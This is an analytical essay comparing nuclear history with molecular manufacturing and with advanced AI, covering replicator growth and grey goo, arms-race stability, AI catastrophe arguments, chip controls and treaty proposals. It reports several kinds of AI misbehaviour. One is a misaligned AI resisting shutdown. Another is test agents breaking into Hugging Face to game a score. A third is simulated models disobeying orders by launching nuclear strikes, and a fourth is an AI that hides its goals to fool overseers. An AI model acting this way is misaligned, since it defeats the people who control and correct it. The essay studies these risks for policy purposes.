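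According to AI Frontiers, there is more danger in how AI affects human decisions. AI could intensify arms races, help deceive leaders with forged images, and guide manoeuvring missiles. Radars detect such missiles late, so leaders might have less than ten minutes to decide instead of 15–30. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer wrote for SIPRI in 2025 that AI in conventional forces can also raise nuclear risk, for instance by making a rival's hidden missiles easier to find. In the 1960s the United States already expected only three to seven minutes' notice of missiles from submarines off its coast, but more missiles that are detected late would make short warning normal.

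Automation could also weaken the check that worked in 1979. Officers rejected that warning because they could compare NORAD's display with the satellites and radars behind it. If software merged all the sensor data into one assessment and showed only the result, officers would find a software error much harder to notice. But better software might have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused the 1983 false alarm. Whether automation makes false alarms more or less dangerous will depend on whether officers can still see the separate sources and have time to check them.

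## What the same test says about molecular manufacturing

We can check forecasts about nuclear war against eighty years of experience. We have no such record for molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products with machines that position molecules precisely, because nobody has built the machines. It is still a useful second case because it would need no fissile material, and the difficulty of making that material has done much to keep nuclear weapons rare.

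### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler divided technology into two styles: the old one, which runs from flint axes to silicon chips and handles atoms in bulk, and a new one that would control individual molecules. The new style's basic machine, the assembler, would look like a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors would bring molecules to the arm, a tape would direct its movements, and chemical reactions would bond each piece to the product.

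Drexler's best evidence came from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that follow instructions in RNA and join amino acids into proteins. He expected engineers to design new proteins, build the first crude assemblers with them, and then move on to stronger materials.

Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology consists of fine particles, coatings and other materials that factories make in bulk, and little of it works this way. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, quotes a researcher who counts the carbon particles in car tyres as nanotechnology, and a textbook that traces the subject back to Roman glass containing tiny grains of gold and silver. Neither product can position a molecule or build a copy of itself. Drexler's vision helped establish the field, but Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*,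 note that scientists in the field later played the idea down in favour of more achievable work.

### From one machine to 69 billion

An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Drexler calculated how fast such machines might multiply, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage at length.

He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer. The total was less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to leave a wide margin. A machine that places a million atoms a second would need 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, to build a copy of that size. He thought this speed was reasonable because the fastest natural enzymes process almost a million molecules a second.

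Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so one machine working alone would build 36 copies. But if every copy also copies itself, the number of machines doubles each period, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. After 36 doublings there are 2^36, or about 69 billion. If their atoms weigh as much as carbon on average, the machines together would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. About eight hours later they would weigh a tonne.

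This works only under favourable conditions:

- The machines have all the raw material they can use. Drexler puts them in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and growth stops when the bottle runs dry. Another design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* sits in a special chemical bath for the same reason.
- Fuel reaches every machine fast enough, including those in the middle of the crowd.
- The heat escapes. Assembly of this kind might release about 100 million joules per kilogram of product. At one copy every 1,000 seconds, a kilogram of machines would give off 100 kilowatts, as much as fifty electric kettles.
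- The machines make almost no mistakes.
- No machine wears out. Freitas and Merkle think real ones would probably fail after some number of copies.

Copying mistakes greatly slow growth over many doublings. If one misplaced atom ruins a copy and the machine misplaces one atom in a billion, each copy has about a 37% chance of working, so the population grows by 37% per period instead of 100%. After ten hours there would be about 80,000 working machines instead of 69 billion. With one mistake in 100 million atoms, fewer than one copy in 20,000 would work, and the population would hardly grow. Drexler expected designers to add redundant parts so that a machine could tolerate some faults. That seems plausible, but the extra parts would make the machine larger and slower to copy.

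### Whether it could work

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He said that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, and that a machine controlling all of them would need more fingers than could fit in the space. The fingers would also be made of atoms, some of which would stick to whatever the fingers were holding.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed using fingers to handle single atoms. In his designs, a tool carries a small reactive molecule and presses it against the right spot. He noted that ribosomes build proteins reliably without fingers. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out many of the materials an assembler would have to make. Drexler said his machines would need neither water nor enzymes. Smalley thought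 this left Drexler without any known chemistry for the job.

Smalley's objection is strong against a machine that can make every possible arrangement of atoms. It is weaker against one with a limited set of reactions, which might be enough for a factory or a weapon. But Drexler relied on calculations and a comparison with living cells, and he had no working example.

At the request of Congress, the US National Research Council reviewed the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its panel accepted that theorists could do the calculations, but found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems would achieve. Drexler's ten-hour example depends on those quantities, so the review left open whether it is achievable and gave no reason to rely on it.

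Researchers have since made the most progress on the first part of Drexler's route. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long protein would fold. Computer programs now do this well for many proteins, and other programs design new ones. David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2025 Listov and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute reported enzymes they had designed by computer for a standard test reaction, without the usual rounds of laboratory improvement. The fastest handled about 30 molecules a second. That was a large advance, but Drexler's machine would need about a year to copy itself at 30 steps a second.

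Other devices come closer to machinery with moving parts. Scanning tunnelling microscopes can push single atoms into place, as Umbrello and Baum point out, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making molecules whose movements they could control. In 2013 a group led by David Leigh in Manchester built a molecular machine that moved along a track, collected three amino acids and joined them in order. The machine was slow and used up its track. Each of these devices does one narrow job. No laboratory has reported a general-purpose assembler, and nobody has shown how to get from designed proteins to one.

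### Replicators that eat the biosphere

If such machines are possible, some might escape and feed on living things. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who knew the subject called this the grey goo problem. He thought it was worse than nuclear war in one respect. Devastating the Earth with bombs would take large amounts of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, but a single speck made of ordinary elements might destroy all life.

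Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how fast this could happen. If copying speed were the only limit, a single machine of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert all the carbon in living things in about two hours. But the machines would also have to reach that carbon. They would need about a month to cover the Earth if they drifted on the wind from one place, or about six hours if they started from 10,000 evenly spaced places. They might also run short of sulphur, because existing designs contain far more of it than living tissue or rock does, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

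Heat is a stricter limit, because an attacker can't avoid it by releasing replicators in more places. Using the figure of 100 million joules per kilogram, Freitas estimates that replicators adding only about 4°C to global warming would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. He thinks climate monitoring would detect roughly that much warming at once. Faster replicators would run hotter, and people would notice them sooner.

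The warming would begin long before most of the damage. In one of his examples, replicators heat the surface by nearly 20°C, their limit, after converting only 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months, and the last one causes half the damage.

The figure of 20 months depends on a guess about how much energy the machines would waste. Drexler thought that very careful designs might waste only a thousandth as much. The final doubling could then take about 14 hours instead of 19 months for the same 4°C of warming. Freitas knows of no design that could achieve this, and he expects a machine complicated enough to digest every kind of living thing to be wasteful. This is reasonable, but better engineering could prove him wrong.

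Airborne replicators would leave much less time. Freitas considers tiny machines, made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, that build copies of themselves from the air and run on sunlight. After 1.85 days they would block 1% of sunlight, which existing instruments could detect. About three and a half hours later they would block most of it. Better dust monitors might detect the machines at a millionth of the density that blocks 1% of sunlight, which by the same formula would give about 14 hours' warning.

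Freitas's proposed defence is a million launch sites, each holding 88 kg of non-replicating machines that drag fine nets through the air. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, so the sky might still go dark before the first sweep finished. The replicators would then be short of sunlight and multiply much more slowly, which he thinks would let the nets catch up.

Governments would have to build this defence in advance, using molecular manufacturing as advanced as the attacker's. Freitas recommends starting with infrared satellites, research on defences and an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate. His limits give the world time to respond, but that time would be enough only if the world had already prepared.

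### Factories that cannot run wild

Grey goo could start by accident only if somebody built machines that could survive outdoors, and a manufacturer would have little reason to build them. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", that useful production doesn't require free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler summarised their view that systems that don't replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

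*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) had already described such a system. Many tiny fabricators stay fixed inside a factory, and each makes a small part. The factory joins the parts into larger and larger blocks until it has a product big enough to use. It can also make a second factory, so production can still double. But a fabricator can't move around, find its own fuel or decide what to build. Someone has to supply the factory with chemicals and power and instruct it to make a copy, so it could not spread through a forest on its own any more than a car plant could.

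In 1986 Drexler had suggested safeguards for machines that do replicate. Designers could add counters that stop the machines after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. They could also arrange the machines' instructions so that a random change would disable a machine instead of letting it evolve.

These choices could prevent an accident but not a deliberate attack, because an attacker would leave the safeguards out. Drexler thought that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than defences against them. He also thought that only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development forever, and that such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the replicators. Bostrom described a similar dilemma three decades later.

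Freitas is a little more hopeful, because he expects that building a machine that can consume the whole biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort. If so, few groups could build one at first. Better design software might later make it easier, much as the gas centrifuge did for uranium enrichment.

### Why an arms race might be less stable

Drexler complained in 2004 that talk of grey goo had distracted people from serious issues, including strategic competition. The physicist Mark Gubrud had described the danger of such competition in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Mike Treder and Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also raised it in the early 2000s, as did the German physicist Jürgen Altmann in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006).

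They argue that a state whose factories could copy themselves could make drones, missiles or new kinds of weapons quickly and at very low cost. Its engineers might test a new model within days, before a rival had countered the last one. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article on the technology's social effects, reports that Treder and Phoenix expect the first tools for positioning atoms to make better tools, which would make better ones still. Progress might therefore speed up suddenly after the first success.

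The raw materials would be carbon and other common elements, so inspectors could not limit weapons by guarding an ingredient. A factory could switch from making shoes to making weapons within a day. A state could hide its stockpile, or keep only the factories and designs and build the weapons in a crisis. Its rivals would have to guess how much it had, and a cautious government would guess high.

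Rapid doubling could also reward whoever acts first. Suppose two states have equal factories, and one starts a military build-up a week before the other. If factories take a year to double, the early state gains a lead of just over 1%. If they double every day, it has 128 times the other's capacity until it runs short of energy, land or materials. The other state might therefore attack as soon as it suspected a build-up, and the early state would have reason to expect such an attack. This raises the loss from waiting in the earlier first-strike calculation.

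Drexler expected something similar in 1986. He thought that if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt, the leading power would probably use its temporary advantage to make sure nobody caught up. The small American arsenal of the late 1940s made a preventive war risky, but a state whose factories doubled daily would not have a small arsenal for long.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Molecular manufacturing, if it works as its advocates expect |
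|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Several kilograms of fissile material per bomb | None, once somebody has a factory |
| Time to build a large arsenal | Years | Perhaps days or weeks |
| Signs that outsiders can detect | Enrichment plants, reactors, tests and silos | Perhaps nothing that distinguishes a weapons factory from a civilian one |
| Advantage of striking first | Small if the victim can still retaliate | Perhaps large, because a short lead can grow quickly |
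| Possible uses | Destruction and threats | Also spying, assassination and control of a population |
| Limits that designers could build in | Locks on finished weapons | Factories that reject dangerous designs |
| Evidence that it works | Two wartime attacks and more than 2,000 tests | Calculations, living cells and simple laboratory devices |

The right-hand column describes a mature technology. At first the factory would be the scarce ingredient, and Drexler wanted the leading power to use that period. It could give everyone limited assemblers that make houses and computers but not weapons, and destroy the records of how it built the first assembler. He expected this only to delay rivals. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge suggests the delay might be longer than he thought, since even people with good records may have to relearn much of the skill.

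The claim about striking first is the least certain part of the argument. A state with missile submarines could answer an attack by millions of drones with nuclear weapons, so the attacker would also have to find the submarines. Cheap production would help defenders too, because they could scatter decoys and spare factories. Umbrello and Baum expect molecular manufacturing to improve the prospects for nuclear disarmament but also to increase violence by rogue groups. They don't quantify either effect.

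### Giving the technology up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the dangers justified stopping some research. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large programmes. He feared that small groups might use nanotechnology, genetic engineering or robotics to cause mass destruction with little more than knowledge. He called for relinquishment, meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

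The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would require something close to a totalitarian state, deprive people of great benefits, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can replicate in the natural environment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* likewise argues that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow responsible groups working on defences. Joy objected that a defence covering the whole planet would itself be dangerous, because it might attack the biosphere as a faulty immune system attacks the body.

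The history of biological weapons partly supports both men. The American decision has lasted. The Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that followed, but this did not lead to a biological war. If factories doubled in number every day, even a few weeks of cheating could matter far more.

The claim that a ban must fail is one form of the claim that the technology is inevitable. Sparrow, writing about nanotechnology in general, observes that enthusiasts call it inevitable when somebody proposes regulation but precarious when they want public money, friendlier laws or a change in public attitudes. He writes that opponents of regulation typically say first that the technology is good, then that it can't be stopped, and finally that we can't stop it.

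Some enthusiasts try to reconcile these positions by saying that somebody will certainly develop the technology and that only their own country's share of the profits is in doubt. Sparrow answers that each country's research is part of the world's, so if laws and public hostility can stop the work in one country, they may be able to stop it in others. He allows that the two positions might be compatible but doubts that this distinction is enough to reconcile them.

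The history of molecular manufacturing somewhat supports his doubt. Governments have spent many billions of dollars on nanotechnology since 2000, but very little of it on assemblers, and nobody has built one forty years after Drexler's book. If the machines are impossible or extremely hard to build, people have had little to give up. If they are feasible and a lack of support has held them back, restraint is easier than Kurzweil thought, at least for now. A working demonstration could change this quickly, as Hiroshima did by showing every government that a bomb was possible.

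### What would depend on the technology

The physics matters most for the speed of any arms race. If mistakes and heat mean that factories take a year or more to double, a week's head start gives almost no advantage, and molecular manufacturing is like other industries with military uses. If factories can double in a day, a short delay can leave a state far behind. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, so anyone who forecasts near-certain catastrophe is assuming an answer to an open scientific question.

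If fast, general-purpose factories do work, states could no longer control weapons by controlling a rare ingredient, and anyone with an unrestricted factory could arm much faster than any state can today. Both consequences would follow from the technology itself, regardless of states' politics. Together they would remove the main physical reason why individuals have never had nuclear weapons.

Accidental grey goo would not follow from molecular manufacturing, because manufacturers could use fixed factories and would have commercial reasons to prefer them. The danger of a deliberate release would depend on how many people could build a replicator that survives outdoors, and on whether defences were ready before one was built. The difficulty of designing such a replicator is partly technical, but governments can influence whether defences come first by funding them and sensors early.

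War would depend more on politics. Two rivals that developed the factories together, or let each other's inspectors watch them continuously, would have less reason to fear a sudden build-up. But they would need to agree to this before either had a large lead, and to detect cheating within days. Nuclear arms control never had to work that fast, and the dispute over Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty lasted five years.

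Drexler also feared that an oppressive state with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its people as workers and might kill them. In a democracy, he thought, the same machines would mean only that the government no longer needed people as bureaucrats or taxpayers, so the danger depends almost entirely on who controls the factories.

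## Whether the nuclear comparison carries over to artificial intelligence

Companies already sell AI systems that write software and operate computers, and they are working on more powerful ones. Some researchers expect this work to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost every kind of mental work. They disagree about whether superintelligence would end in catastrophe, and many of them use nuclear history to decide what governments should do.

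### How researchers use nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some cover the first attempts to control the bomb in the 1940s. Others cover strategy between rival states, international bodies such as the IAEA, or safety rules for nuclear power stations.

Many of these researchers borrow nuclear concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will protect their lead. Still others cite the proposals of 1946,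 in which American officials called for an international monopoly on uranium mining, as a precedent for at least discussing bold ideas such as an international monopoly on advanced chips.

The same researchers list many ways the comparison fails. AI has uses across the economy, while a bomb has very few. Software is harder to find and count than warheads, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Private companies lead AI development. No event has persuaded governments of the danger of AI the way Hiroshima persuaded them of the danger of nuclear weapons.

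Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but her choice of works favours the comparison. She left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI, so scholars who see no lessons for AI in nuclear history are probably missing. Her review is a good guide to how people use the analogy, but we can't judge from it whether the lessons they draw are right.

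### Would superintelligence kill everyone?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, whoever builds it and whatever they intend.

Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to tell what its goals are. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might pursue something that only looked like helpfulness during training. Whatever its goal, it could use energy and materials that people need, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.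 It would also be far more capable than we are, so we would lose, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

This claim is conditional, like Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, but it assumes that training methods stay as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anybody has to build a superintelligence, and they campaign for an international ban.

The philosopher Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that people who reason this way project the goals of evolved creatures onto machines. Animals deceive and fight because this helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and AI has no such history. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to behave this way, because it can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources. That is plausible for a system that pursues one goal relentlessly for years, but it is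 less clear that training will produce such systems.

Some evidence supports the first half of their argument. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that investigated, reported that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Training had apparently produced systems that pursued a high score in ways nobody intended. But the incident doesn't show that a more capable system would kill people, or that better training couldn't remove the fault.

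### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but this would take decades, because companies have to turn new models into products and customers have to change how they work. Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in hospitals and aviation, because regulators demand proof of safety. This gives institutions time to find and correct problems.

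They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, arguing that even a very capable system needs access to money, machines or networks to do much harm. On this view, people can limit that access, monitor the system and install ways to shut it down without first working out how to give it safe goals, so the technology does not determine a single outcome.

The main objection is that AI could do damage before any cautious institution adopts it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks gave no protection. A company can also use a new model immediately to help design the next one, and an army that fears a rival may accept risks that an airline would refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-in was an ordinary security failure that better isolation would have prevented. That is probably true, but companies would have to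 keep applying such controls while competing to be first. Their argument is more convincing about what institutions could do than about what they will do.

### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to compare these views. They start with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers describe four main ways this could happen:

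- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, so extremely powerful AI never arrives. The challenge is that progress has been fast, investment is huge, and AI may help to improve AI. Even millions of systems with merely human abilities could be dangerous if they ran the economy and the weapons.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But governments don't agree on the danger, the technology is profitable, and each developer expects its rivals to carry on.
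- **Alignment.** Powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. Indifference to humans would be enough. However, AI and people may compete for resources and control, and companies have little use for an indifferent AI, so they would keep building other kinds.
- **Oversight.** Some powerful systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The challenge is that every safeguard can fail, from a human supervisor to an off switch, and small risks add up over the thousands of years that the philosophers have in mind.

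Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. Its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each is 90%, it is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

| Estimate | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Risk of catastrophe |
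|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 22% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that science or a ban will stop AI first must still be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to bring the risk down to 5%. They also say that a person who gives each story a 5 to 25% chance of success should put the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75^4, or about 32%.

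Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replied that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had not shown that powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity, since states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. They answered that states deter each other, and that deterrence requires roughly comparable power. By Waltz's reasoning, a weak state can deter a strong one, but only because it can still destroy something the strong one values. It is unclear what people could threaten a superintelligence with.

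Another critic, Leonard Dung, pointed out that the list may leave out some ways of surviving, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining dangerous ones, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6% to 3%. The philosophers accepted this in principle but doubted that they had missed much.

The way the question is set up also matters. As Vredenburgh notes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the method starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for exceptions. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite approach and list five routes by which AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone: deliberate killing by states, by other institutions, by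 individuals or by AI itself, and killing that nobody intended. Humanity must block all five to survive. If each has a 90% chance of being blocked, given that the others were, the chance of survival is only 59%.

The strong optimist about survival stories is also 90% confident at every step, but gets a risk of 0.01% instead of 41%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a survival story succeeds only if it deals with every route to catastrophe. A monitoring system that catches rogue AI but lets terrorists misuse obedient AI would leave humanity exposed. People who feel 90% confident in a survival story may be thinking of only one of the dangers.

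### Why near-certainty is hard to defend

To be 95% sure of catastrophe, a person must think that each of the four survival stories fails about 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares set the two plateaus aside, because their claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. To be equally sure, they would still need alignment and oversight each to fail about 97.5% of the time. If a realistic method gave either alignment or oversight a decent chance of working, catastrophe would not be inevitable. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges do not prove alignment will fail, so their argument supports a serious risk of catastrophe but does not show that it is inevitable.

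But the escapes can fail together, as several of the bomb's safeguards did at Goldsboro. A system that hides its goals could go through alignment training unchanged and then fool its overseers. If the moderate optimist thinks oversight fails 80% of the time once alignment has failed, their estimate of the risk rises from 6% to 10%.

The long time frame also makes the survival stories look weaker than they might be. A ban that lasted fifty years would count as a failure if AI destroyed humanity later, but it might give researchers enough time to make alignment work.

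### Chips and uranium

Nuclear history bears most directly on the survival story in which AI is banned. Inspectors can keep watch over fissile material, and many researchers hope they can do the same with advanced chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, and only a few companies can make them. Hatz writes that Girish Sastry and colleagues developed this idea in detail but also described its limits. Chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and controls on training can't stop others from obtaining a trained model once someone has released it.

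| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Several kilograms of fissile material per bomb | Very many advanced chips to train a leading model, far fewer to run it |
| Visible facilities | Reactors, enrichment plants and silos | Large data centres, which look much the same whatever they are computing |
| Ownership | States | Mostly private companies |
| Copying | Every new bomb needs more material | A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy |
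| Commercial value | Almost none for the weapon itself | Very high, often for the same models that pose the danger |
| Source of the danger | People who fire or mishandle the weapon | People who misuse the system, and possibly the system itself |

Unlike a limit on fissile material, a limit on chips would weaken with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by two thirds each year. After five years it would take about 400 chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. Inspectors could lower the legal limit as methods improved, but they would then have to watch far more places.

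Ease of copying is an even larger difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that a state with a stolen bomb design still faced years of work. Someone who stole a trained model could use it the same day if they had enough chips to run it.

AI's commercial value makes restraint harder. South Korea could give up its bomb programme and keep its nuclear power stations, but a country that gave up the most advanced AI would lose income and perhaps medical discoveries as well as military strength.

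If AI itself is the danger, a treaty would be much easier to reach than the Baruch Plan was, provided governments believed in the danger. In 1946 the state with the bomb had a real advantage to give up. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner of a race to superintelligence dies with everyone else, so each government has a selfish reason to stop even if its rival won't agree to. But President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

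### Proposals for treaties

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on unsupervised collections of powerful chips, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and would have states use force against a data centre that broke it. Such a strict limit would leave some margin in case training methods improve, but it would also require inspectors almost everywhere, the problem the Acheson-Lilienthal report sought to avoid.

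In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a less intrusive approach. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be of little practical use for training new ones. The pause might last ten years. Because so few firms make advanced chips, inspectors could concentrate on the factories.

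This would keep most of the commercial value of today's AI, which makes it easier to accept than a ban on powerful chips. Its main weakness is that companies and governments would have to hand over or disable very large numbers of existing chips, or accept inspectors in the data centres.

Nuclear history gives some reason for optimism about verifying an AI treaty. In a study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that verification might become no harder than it is for nuclear weapons if it focused on chips and if governments developed the methods early. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues are more pessimistic about the politics. They note that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. If the same holds for AI, a treaty that froze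 an American lead would not appeal to China.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue more narrowly for agreements on military AI and ask AI researchers to develop ways of checking compliance. They point to the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument that could show whether an AI system would start a war. In simulations they cite, language models sometimes disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

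Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing power that armed forces use for AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test. It is open to doubt, because a small model that steers a drone may need little computing power, and an army could train its models in a civilian data centre.

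Fujimoto and Benz also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system because so many private and public laboratories do research with both peaceful and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Other critics fear that inspections would expose a country's weaknesses to its enemies, or that arms control can't change the interests that lead to conflict. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the difficulty makes research on verification more urgent. That seems right, but it gives governments no reason to trust an agreement today. For now, Fujimoto and Benz think less demanding steps, such as sharing information about military AI, may be more realistic.

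### The position in late 2026

After the summer's incidents, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the most advanced work enough for safety research to keep up. On 30 November he outlined legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main measures, including independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

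If the United States slowed down alone, it would use up its lead over China, which Trump puts at a year or more. If American companies produced two such models a year and waited 90 days each time, they would lose about half a year of that lead annually, so a one-year lead would last about two years. Amodei's proposal could therefore gain a limited amount of time without China's agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of acting alone. It also cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

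Others want a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would outlaw superintelligence, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that superintelligence would be hard to define in law. Computers already exceed humans at many tasks, so regulators would have to decide how broad a range of abilities to prohibit. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, but that small ones rarely persuade anyone. So far the incidents of 2026 have led to bills and talks, but no ban.

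Some people building AI now question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is coming and that the only question is how to make it safe.

In September Trump and Xi agreed that the United States and China would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The American government calls it a dialogue on "superintelligence", but Trump uses that word for AI in general. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not open its work to China while it was ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the November talks would cover methods for testing advanced models and keeping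 human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, Reuters reported. Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. But VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement.

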